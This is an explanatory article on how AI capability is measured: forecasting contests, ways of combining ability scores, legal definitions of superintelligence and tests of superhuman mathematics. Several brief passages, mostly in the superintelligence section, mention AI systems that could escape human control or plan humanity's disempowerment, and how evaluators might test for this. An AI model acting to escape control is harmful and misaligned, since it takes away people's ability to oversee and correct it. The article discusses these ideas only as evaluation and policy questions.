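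Another group reported in 2024 that its system had narrowly beaten a human crowd on 177 past questions, scoring 0.0934 against the crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). The system won only after Platt scaling, a correction that uses earlier results to make probabilities more or less extreme. If events given a 70% chance had happened 80% of the time, for example, the correction would raise later 70% forecasts to about 80%. The group didn't apply the correction to the crowd's forecasts, and without it the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Other researchers couldn't reproduce the win on different questions. Claims like these are weak evidence until a system repeats the result on events that have not happened yet.

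### Easy questions, short deadlines and events without precedent

Some questions about the future can be answered mostly by looking things up. Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench's market questions include whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, which a system can largely answer from climate data. AI systems have an advantage on such questions because they can search far more records than a person can. For one Cup question, Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents. Searching records is a forecasting skill, but success at it is little evidence of how well a system would judge a situation with few records.

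The deadlines are also short. The Cup lasts four months, while governments and companies often need forecasts several years ahead. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic thinks people are still better than AI at these longer-range forecasts, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anybody to check.

Forecasts of unprecedented events are the hardest to test, because somebody has to think of an event before writing a question about it. The summer Cup asked whether a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship would infect at least five people who weren't passengers. It could ask this only because the outbreak had already started. Contests therefore tend to test how well forecasters foresee the consequences of a surprise, rather than the surprise itself. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, who wrote *Superforecasting*, think this is still valuable. They have no evidence that superforecasters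 could have foreseen the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they have plenty of evidence that superforecasters can answer questions such as whether the Taliban would then hand over Osama bin Laden.

Success on ordinary questions may not carry over to other kinds. A *conditional* question asks how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when FRI tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed for the article thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

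*Causal* questions are even harder. A weak economy might both help the Democrats win and make a crash more likely, so crashes could be more common after Democratic victories even if the victories didn't cause them. A government choosing a policy needs the causal answer, but contests rarely test causal answers because nobody can observe what would have happened under the other policy.

### Prediction and steering

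In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define intelligence by the work it does and divide that work into two halves, *prediction* and *steering*. Prediction is anticipating what will happen, while steering is choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome. For example, the stock market predicts company results well, though it is nothing like a brain, and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate.

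They argue that testers can score predictions objectively because there is only one reality to check them against. They prefer to score a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Like the Brier score, this rewards honest probabilities, but unlike the Brier score, it gives the same total however a tester divides up a question. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the sky is blue and, if it is, a 90% chance that the ground is dry. This implies a 72% chance of both. If both turn out to be true, the scores for the separate questions, ln 0.8 and ln 0.9, add up to ln 0.72, the score for the combined question. The squared errors add up to 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 for the separate questions, but the squared error for the combined one is 0.078. Metaculus's comparison with the Pros also uses logarithms.

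Testers can't score steering this way unless they know the goal. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled and want opposite results. Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction between prediction and steering with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly stated, the theorem is that any agent that pursues its goals without waste acts as if it gave each outcome a probability and a number for how much it wants that outcome. Testers can check the probabilities against events, but they can't use events to determine which outcomes the agent ought to want.

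If intelligence consists of prediction and steering, a forecasting contest directly tests only prediction. It also gives some evidence about steering, because a forecaster has to decide what to look up, and a physicist may have to design and build an experiment to make a good prediction. But the winner of a contest such as the Metaculus Cup might still be very bad at other tasks that require steering, such as running a shop.

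Chen (2026) compares six definitions of intelligence in *On the universal definition of intelligence* and prefers prediction to IQ tests and learning efficiency. Chen adds the ability to benefit from predictions, because a definition based on prediction alone doesn't explain how they lead to useful behaviour. Betting is one way to test both abilities together, since a bettor profits by spotting wrong prices and staking sensible amounts. A bot from the company FutureSearch made 6% on a $100,000 portfolio between June and September 2026, though a few months of profit could easily be luck.

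Goertzel (2012), in *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, doubts that either prediction or reward-seeking would describe a mind far beyond ours. Such a mind might not experience time as a line from past to future, and prediction might then matter less to it than something we have no concept of. Seeking rewards might be a habit of young minds that live with scarcity. Goertzel also quotes Matt Mahoney's argument that evolution, humanity and the internet already exceed a human brain in knowledge and computing power, though prediction seems a poor description of what they do.

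Goertzel calls these thoughts speculative, and they don't weaken forecasting as a test of whether a system is human-level, because people can score its predictions about next month regardless of how it experiences time. His doubts matter more for using one prediction score to rank minds far more intelligent than ours.

### The limits of prediction

Chance limits how well anyone can forecast. If an event really has an 80% chance, given everything anyone could know, the best possible forecast is 80%, and its average Brier score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. For a fair coin, the best possible average is 0.25, which anyone can get by always forecasting 50%, so a superintelligence would do no better.

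It is hard to say how far an AI system could outperform the superforecasters, who scored 0.081 on ForecastBench (lower is better), because nobody knows how much of that score is due to chance and how much to facts they hadn't found. If every event had about a 91% chance of going one way or the other, a forecaster who knew those chances exactly would score about 0.082 on average, and nobody could expect to do better than the superforecasters did. If the outcomes instead depended on facts the superforecasters hadn't found, a forecaster who had those facts could score close to 0.

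The limit is usually tighter for events further away, because small errors grow over time. Weather forecasts become useless after about 15 days. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring the starting conditions ten times as precisely extends the forecast by less than a week, and another week would require another tenfold increase in precision. Sotala quotes Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, who concludes from this kind of error growth that there is a limit to how intelligent anything can usefully be.

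The limit also depends on the subject. Experts become reliable when the same signs keep leading to the same results and they quickly find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters and chess masters work under these conditions, but stockbrokers and intelligence analysts mostly don't. In an earlier study, Tetlock found that experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than ordinary newspaper readers. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who studied expert judgement, thought such forecasts were impossible because chance events can change history. For example, the 20th century might have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

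Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think people are close to them. Superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away, probably without considering vastly more factors. People can imagine only about three causes interacting at once, while a computer model can include thousands. A subject can also become more predictable as forecasters develop better theories, as happened with the weather. These are reasonable grounds for expecting some superhuman forecasting, but they come from studies of people and can't show how large an AI's lead over people would be.

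On ForecastBench, even a perfect forecaster's lead over superforecasters would look small. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and perfect forecasts give 0. Superforecasters have already covered about two thirds of that distance, so a perfect forecaster would lead them by only about half as much as they lead someone who always answers 50%. Small differences in score can still be valuable. An insurer who knew that a ship had a 1% chance of sinking could charge far less than a rival who put it at 5%, although their Brier scores would differ by only 0.0024 if the ship arrived safely.

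Sotala also argues that a superhuman system wouldn't need to foresee everything. A chess master can't plan a whole game from the first move, but wins by responding better to each position as it arises. A system could do the same in business or war, even if its forecasts for next year were little better than ours. A forecasting contest that scores only probabilities wouldn't measure that advantage.

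## Combining the results into one verdict

Tests of reasoning, vision, memory and forecasting produce separate scores, so anyone who wants a yes-or-no verdict has to combine them. Hendrycks and colleagues add up scores from ten domains, each worth 10%, and count a total of 100% as AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
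| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models are now old, but in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed no others, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still uses the same table. Newer systems would probably score higher in some areas. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is far better than its predecessor at visual puzzles. But full marks for vision would add only 6 points to GPT-5's total and leave its memory storage score at zero.

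### The same scores under other rules

Addition is only one way to combine ten scores. The last column below shows an imaginary system with full marks for everything except memory storage, where it scores zero.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Perfect except for storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 27% | 57% | 90% |
| Median | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Domains at 90% or more | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
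| Lowest score | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The median does not reflect how bad the worst scores are, so the imaginary system gets 100%. Counting the domains at 90% or more leaves out progress below that mark. If GPT-5 had earned 8 points for reasoning instead of 7, its count would still be three. The lowest score reflects only the weakest domain, so by that rule GPT-5 is no better than GPT-4 despite improving in seven domains.

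The average also depends on how much weight each domain gets. Doubling the weight of knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning would raise GPT-5 to 66%, while doubling the weight of the three memory domains would lower it to 50%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, notes that psychologists had settled the structure of the list of domains before anyone applied it to AI. Nobody can therefore drop a domain unnoticed after seeing a system fail it. But the weights were chosen later, by the people who adapted the theory to AI.

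### Whether strength may make up for weakness

These rules differ mainly in how far they let strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Taking the average lets 10 points in mathematics make up for 10 missing points in memory. If the overall result is instead the lowest score, a system that scores zero on any ability gets zero overall, however well it does on the others.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine and say it is "ultimately constrained by its weakest components". Adding the scores conflicts with this, because high scores on other abilities can make up for a missing one in the total. They offer the total for convenience but warn that it could mislead, because a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing the separate scores as well.

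Which rule is better depends on how the work combines the abilities. Suppose an office has ten equally common kinds of job, each of which needs a different one of the ten abilities, and GPT-5's score on each ability is the share of those jobs it gets right. GPT-5 would do 57% of the work correctly, which is its average score. If every job needed all ten abilities, it would fail every time, because it couldn't remember yesterday's instructions. Real work is somewhere in between. Following a film takes hearing, vision and working memory, but proofreading a letter doesn't require hearing.

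Adding the scores is a little stricter than it looks because the tests overlap. For example, a system that can't see also loses points for working memory. A high pass mark also limits how much strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. A system can reach 90% with a zero in one domain, but to reach 95% it needs at least 5 points out of 10 in every domain.

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, read GPT-5's total score as halfway to AGI and expect ordinary research and engineering to cover most of the rest. According to a note on the essay, Khoja, who also worked on the definition, puts the chance of a score of at least 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. "Halfway" is misleading if the remaining points are harder to earn. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 the total rose by 30 points, but the score for memory storage didn't rise at all. Someone could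 get a date for AGI by extending the trend in the total, but not by extending the trend in memory storage.

### The coherence-based measure

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, and that an average hides failures. *Coherence* here means balance between the domains. Fourati's measure uses the *generalized mean*, a formula that includes the ordinary average and several stricter rules:

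$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here n is the number of domains, s is the score in each, and p is an exponent that the tester chooses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lowering p gives the weak scores more influence. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. When p is −1, the result is the harmonic mean. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

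Two systems with two scores each show the effect.

| Exponent p | Scores of 50% and 50% | Scores of 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 40% |
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| −1 | 50% | 18% |
| Minus infinity | 50% | 10% |

Fourati averages the results over all exponents p from −1 to 1 instead of choosing a single exponent. This average is the area under the graph of the results against p, divided by 2, the width of the range.

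| Exponent p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 | 0% | 0% |
| **Coherence-based measure** | **7%** | **24%** |

Readers can check the last row roughly by hand. GPT-5's curve averages about 54% between exponents of 1 and 0.5, 33% between 0.5 and 0, 8% between 0 and −0.5, and nothing after that. The average of those four numbers is 24%. (Fourati used a total of 58%, which Hendrycks and colleagues now give as 57%. With the current scores, the measure comes to about 23%.)

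The zero for memory storage would make the geometric mean zero, and calculating the harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. Fourati therefore replaces each zero with a tiny number, in effect a millionth of full marks. GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% depends on that choice, since a thousandth would have given 31% and a billionth would have given 8%.

The final measure is steadier, since treating the score as exactly zero would lower it only from 23% to 22%. But slight improvements can change it a lot. If GPT-5 had earned 1% of the marks for memory storage instead of none, its total would have risen by only a tenth of a point, but its coherence score would have risen from 23% to 36%. The domain scores aren't precise enough to distinguish these two cases, because Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points and describe current models' memory storage as "near 0%", which could mean either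 0% or 1%.

Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that earns 30% for memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. With the current scores, its total would be only 60%, but its coherence score would more than double, to about 54%. Fourati takes this to show how much a system gains when developers fix its worst weakness. Some of that gain, though, comes from the memory storage score no longer being zero.

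The measure can also rank systems oddly. The imaginary system that is perfect except for memory storage gets about 38%, slightly less than a system with 40% in every domain. Yet many employers would prefer the first system, because the second would be poor at everything, while the first could do a day's legal research as well as a well-educated adult, as long as it didn't need to remember the case the next week.

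The verdict from a strict rule also depends on how someone divides up the abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* describes a version of CHC theory in which long-term storage and retrieval are one broad ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had kept them together, GPT-5 would have earned 4 points out of 20 for that ability, no zero would need replacing, and its geometric mean over the nine domains would be 54%.

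Dividing the abilities more finely has the opposite effect. When Fourati used geometric means inside each domain as well, GPT-5's score for hearing fell from 60% to almost nothing, and its score for reasoning fell from 70% to 19%. Fourati concludes that the original domain scores are inflated and that even 24% is generous. But by the same method, a person who can't tell which of two notes is higher would get zero for music and only about 25% for hearing, even with full marks for everything else in that domain. Helen Keller, with zeros for vision and hearing, would have had a geometric mean of about 5% at best over the ten domains. Fourati's 100% describes an ideal system, and without coherence scores for real people, we can't tell how far 24% is below a human score.

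Fourati offers two comparisons as evidence that the measure tracks real ability. GPT-5's 24% is close to the 10% and 18% that two versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Two near matches are weak evidence, because a different pair of benchmarks could have matched the ordinary average instead. ARC-AGI-2 also tests one kind of reasoning, so Opus 5's 90% on it is not evidence of how well that model hears or remembers.

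Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence, and recommends reporting the ordinary average alongside the coherence score. A large gap between the two shows that a system's abilities are uneven, which the average alone would not show.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) object to placing minds on one scale, along which AI moves from narrow systems to human-level general intelligence and then to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are vast numbers of goals and environments, a system can be good with some and hopeless with others, and no way of listing and weighting them is uniquely correct. If one model of intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, another equally plausible model will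 give it a very different score. They say this also applies to formulas that penalize serious weaknesses, which would include the coherence-based measure.

Legg and Hutter's formula gives simpler environments more weight. But its results depend on the choice of reference computer, so it doesn't settle what the weights should be.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI can combine superhuman ability with mistakes that few people would make. An image recognition program might identify objects reliably in a huge range of conditions and then confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. They argue that such a mistake doesn't show that the program lacks general intelligence, since optical illusions fool people too and nobody concludes that people lack it. If intelligence were a single quantity, one such mistake might show that the program was far below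 our level. Similarly, an excellent result on an IQ test doesn't show that a system is capable in general.

They build on work by another philosopher, Susan Schneider, who thinks that today's chatbots would have to become worse at some things to resemble an ordinary person. She warns that people who expect humanlike AI to arrive before superintelligent AI could be caught off guard.

GPT-5's uneven scores fit this description well, but some comparisons are not arbitrary. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in all ten domains, so it ranks at least as high under any rule that never penalises a better score. The weights matter when each side is better at something, as with GPT-5 and a typical adult. "GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4" is therefore a much safer claim than "GPT-5 is 57% of the way to human level". A system with full marks in every domain would also get full marks overall under every rule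 described here.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument also depends partly on how strongly abilities are correlated. They say that reducing intelligence to one number loses more information when the correlations are weaker. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured these correlations using published scores for 39 language models. For the 19 models with results on five common tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with typically 40 to 60% in people. Part of the reason is that newer models tend to be better at everything, but after Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the factor still accounted for 77%.

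A single score therefore loses little information on these tests. Krakauer thinks this is changing as developers specialise. On four of the tests, the factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024 on. However, the second group contained just four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor. By then, scores on some of the tests were also bunched near the maximum, which can make correlations look weaker than they are.

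Krakauer also found that once the general factor was removed, most of the remaining correlations between tests were negative, with an average of −0.24. Removing the factor would produce an average of about −0.25 even if models did not trade one skill for another, because all five tests contributed almost equally to it. What remains of each model's five scores must therefore add up to about zero, so a high one forces others down. A more informative finding is that models that were better than expected at advanced science tended to be worse than expected at school arithmetic problems. This held in both periods with enough models to check.

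None of these tests measures hearing or memory across days. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is therefore stronger for comparisons between a language model and a person than for comparisons between language models on written tests.

### Reporting only a profile

Testers could avoid choosing a rule by publishing only the cognitive profile, as Burnell and colleagues propose. A clinic that wanted a system to transcribe interviews could then look at the system's score for hearing, and a family that wanted a long-term tutor could look at the score for memory storage. A profile also shows researchers which abilities need work, which they can't learn from a total of 57%.

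But each score in a profile is itself a sum of scores for narrower abilities. GPT-5's 7 points for reasoning include full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction, and nothing for adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback. Its 4 points for vision include a zero for visual reasoning. Testers who don't want strengths to hide weaknesses should therefore publish the narrower scores too. For a similar reason, *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which rates how independently a system can work, proposes adding CHC-style tests so that brittle shortcuts can't compensate for missing abilities.

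A profile also leaves readers to combine the scores themselves, and they may not say how they did it. A company could emphasise GPT-5's mathematics while a critic emphasises its memory, and both could claim to describe the system fairly. A law or contract that depends on whether a system is human-level needs a stated rule for combining the scores.

To judge whether a system is human-level, a minimum score for each ability makes more sense than an average. Calling a system human-level on a set of abilities means that it matches people on each of them, so strength in mathematics can't make up for weak memory. An average is better for measuring how much systems have improved. The minimums can differ between abilities, but the judge should set them before seeing the results. If a judge required 8 points out of 10 for reasoning, working memory and memory storage, and 5 for speed, GPT-5 would fall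 short on all four and fail despite its full marks for mathematics.

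## Deciding when a system is superintelligent

A system can be human-level by matching people on each ability, but it has to beat them to be superintelligent. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". To apply this definition, a judge must decide how large a margin is enough, which domains the system may lack, and which humans it has to beat.

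### Taking Bostrom's definition apart

Bostrom gives no number for "greatly exceeds", and many tests leave no room for a large lead. On the invented contract test, the best person scored 97 out of 100, so even a perfect system would lead by only three points. But that system might finish in two seconds instead of two hours, or answer a million questions without a mistake where the person would get 30,000 wrong. A tester therefore needs a measure that can show a large lead, such as speed, error rate or the hardest problem solved.

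The qualifier "virtually all" is necessary because in some domains nobody can do much better than people already do. A superintelligence could not beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, or predict the toss of a fair coin better than chance. But "virtually" doesn't specify how many other exceptions are acceptable. If a system were far ahead of people in 95 domains out of 100, few people would object if the other five included wine tasting and whistling. But if they included remembering last week's instructions, the system would struggle with much of the work in the 95. It is therefore safer to specify in advance which exceptions are permitted than to count them.

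A system could be compared with one person or with many people working together. In a 1998 essay, Bostrom compared superintelligence with "the best human brains" and said that companies and the scientific community did not qualify as superintelligences, partly because nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community. The choice of comparison can change the result. In Epoch AI's 2025 mathematics competition, o4-mini beat the average team but not all the teams combined. An employer who wants to replace an analyst only needs to compare the system with one person. Someone who worries that a system could escape human control should compare it with many people working together, because it would face governments with thousands of staff and powerful computers of their own.

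### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom describes three possible forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. In his example, a copy of a human brain running 10,000 times faster than the original could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. For example, ten thousand copies of a good engineer could each design a different part of an aircraft and share every change immediately. A collective superintelligence works best on problems that can be divided into parts. Existing systems include companies and research communities, so it must outperform organised groups as well as individuals.

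Bostrom defines a *quality superintelligence* as a system that is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". He compares its advantage over people with people's advantage over chimpanzees. A chimpanzee whose brain ran a million times faster would probably still not learn algebra, so speed doesn't seem to explain the whole difference between the two species.

The three forms of superintelligence need different tests. Short time limits would reveal speed, and a large project would reveal whether many copies can cooperate. Testing for quality would require problems that people fail no matter how long they have. Bostrom thinks a system with any one form could eventually develop the technology to create the others, so it might not stay limited to that form.

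### Other definitions, including those in bills

Superintelligence is the top level on the scale from Morris and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defined the term for its model of AI progress.

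American politicians have written definitions too. In the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2025) proposed a federal testing programme that would assess, among other things, whether AI systems could become superintelligent. A year later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban, and *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarises its terms.

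| Definition | How much better | Than whom | At what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | "greatly exceeds" | "humans" | "virtually all domains of interest" |
| Morris and colleagues | "outperforms" | "100% of humans" | Most of a wide range of non-physical tasks |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | "significantly outperform" | "all humans" | "essentially all cognitive tasks" |
| AI Futures Project | By twice the best humans' lead over the median professional | The best humans | "virtually all cognitive tasks" |
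| Hawley and Blumenthal | "match or exceed" | Humans | "most domains or tasks" |
| Sanders and Casar | "match or exceed" | Humans | "a broad range of domains or tasks" |

Morris and colleagues require a system to beat the best person at each task, even if only narrowly. The *Statement* requires a significant margin but doesn't specify its size. The AI Futures Project sets the margin at twice the best person's lead over the median professional, which doesn't work on every scale. If the median lawyer scores 74 on the contract test and the best person scores 97, the best person leads by 23 points. A superintelligence would then have to beat the best person by 46 points and score 143, but the maximum is 100.

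Both bills set a lower bar for ability, since a system that only matches humans can satisfy "match or exceed". Hawley and Blumenthal's bill also requires that the AI be able to work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments, and that it have the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. An AI no cleverer than an ordinary adult could therefore count as superintelligent under their bill if it met both requirements. An AI that outperformed everyone but could only answer single questions might not count, unless a simple harness would let it work alone, because the bill also covers AI that people can "easily" modify to meet the definition.

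Accounts of the Sanders and Casar bill differ on how it defines superintelligence. Their summary uses the wording in the table, but Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes them as defining it as AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". A system that equalled people in 40 domains out of 100 and beat them in none could fall under the summary's wording but not the quoted one. The difference matters because violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

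Under the same bill, a system also counts as superintelligent if it could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", whatever its other abilities. This standard measures the system against organised humanity. Evaluators could not let a system make an actual attempt, so they would have to infer the answer from safer tests, such as simulated attacks on computer networks.

The bills use a simpler measure, the number of calculations used in training, for duties that apply before anyone has built a superintelligence. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require testing of any system whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. The Sanders and Casar bill sets the threshold for its pause at 10²⁵, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026), which reported in November that the bill was still in committee. A developer can estimate the number of calculations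 before training starts, but can't know in advance whether the system will match people in most domains.

### The White House's "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the new term means the same as "artificial intelligence" does in current law. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set. It contains no comparison with people, so an email filter that predicts which messages are spam could count as Super Intelligence.

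The same day, Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* summarises the accord's provisions on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but mentions no standard for how capable a system must be to count as superintelligent. The commitments apply to companies that develop frontier models (the most advanced ones), so they can work without a definition of superintelligence.

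The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a legal definition. It doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public, and according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*, only Congress could make it law. Until there is a legal definition, an official announcement that an agency uses "SI" isn't evidence that the agency has anything beyond ordinary AI.

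### Measuring ability above the human level

Human examiners have trouble judging systems more capable than they are. An examiner who can't solve a problem usually can't write its answer key, and may prefer a wrong answer that sounds confident to a correct one that is hard to follow. Testers have a few ways to work around this problem, but each works only for some abilities.

Some problems are much easier to check than to solve. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. With numbers hundreds of digits long, a laptop can still check an answer in a moment, though finding one may be beyond any computer in existence. Testers can use such problems to measure a system whose ability far exceeds their own, but other tasks, such as writing a hospital's ten-year plan, have no similar check.

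In games, a system's strength can be measured by its results against opponents. Chess uses *Elo ratings*, which have no maximum, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result. The best human has a rating of about 2,840 and an ordinary grandmaster about 2,500, a gap of 340 points. The AI Futures Project's rule would put a superintelligent player twice that gap above the best human, at 2,840 + 680 = 3,520, which means scoring about 98% against the best human. Rating lists put the strongest programs above 3,600, though those ratings come mostly from games between programs. Matches between programs can also show further improvement after a program has beaten a human champion. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and its successor AlphaGo Zero then beat that version 100–0.

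Real outcomes can show whether a system's choices are good even if nobody understands its reasoning. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches patients. If 30% of a system's candidates succeeded, it would be choosing drugs well, whatever chemists thought of its choices. But the trials would take years, and a small sample could mislead. If each of ten candidates had the usual 10% chance, there would still be a 7% chance that three or more succeeded.

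Testers can also use questions that people have tried and failed to answer. A system that answers one correctly has done better than everyone who tried, at least on that question. How impressive that is depends on who tried. When AI systems began solving open problems in mathematics, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* pointed out that it was hard to tell how much effort people had put into those problems or whether the answers mattered.

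### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues problems posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996). It listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, when Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* came out in September 2026. Some of the unsolved problems had received little attention and were probably easy, so Bloom picked 68 that seemed both difficult and important. Each would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it.

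An AI system must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so nobody has to trust the system or follow its argument. Each system gets one attempt per problem, with a $300 budget, a 72-hour limit and no internet access.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, GPT-6 Astra brought its total to five. It succeeded in all six attempts at one problem, but in only one of three at two others. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved.

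People had solved none of these problems by August 2026, so any score above zero, even 3%, was more than they had managed. GPT-6 Astra failed 66 problems in the main test, so it can't reliably solve such problems, but this doesn't show that it is worse than mathematicians, who had failed them too.

The score may also understate how often the model can find a proof, because writing a proof in Lean can take a huge amount of work. An OpenAI model had earlier disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the paper could cite.

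By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* on 6 October 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports that they include work on the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, and on a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

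Some of these results have been verified more thoroughly than others. If a manuscript comes with a Lean proof, anyone can check the proof on a computer. OpenAI itself warns that results without one could contain errors, so specialists have to read them. Refereeing a mathematics paper usually takes months or longer, so few of the 722 can have been peer reviewed by the end of November.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explained when OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August. A translation that left out the word "infinite" could turn a hard problem into an easy one. Epoch AI reduces this risk by finalizing the formal statements before any model attempts them.

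Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom replied that the model had found solutions in published papers that he hadn't known about. The August results drew a milder version of this complaint. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented each result as solving or substantially advancing a long-standing open problem, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. A proof that builds on other people's ideas can still be correct and useful, but it is weaker evidence that the model has surpassed human mathematicians.

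In September, OpenAI said that the same unreleased model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for flowing liquids always have smooth solutions. This claim will take the longest to settle. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, waits at least two years after publication to see whether mathematicians accept it.

Testers could also have fewer good unsolved problems to choose from. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, fears that researchers may stop sharing promising questions because others can now direct huge amounts of AI effort at them (quoted in Willison, 2026).

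### What success in one field says about others

Stockfish beats everyone at chess but can't write a sentence, which shows that a program can be superhuman in one field and have no ability in others. General language models are a harder case, because those that do well on one written test tend to do well on others. Yet GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath while failing most of *HumanSightBench*'s counting questions, which people find easy.

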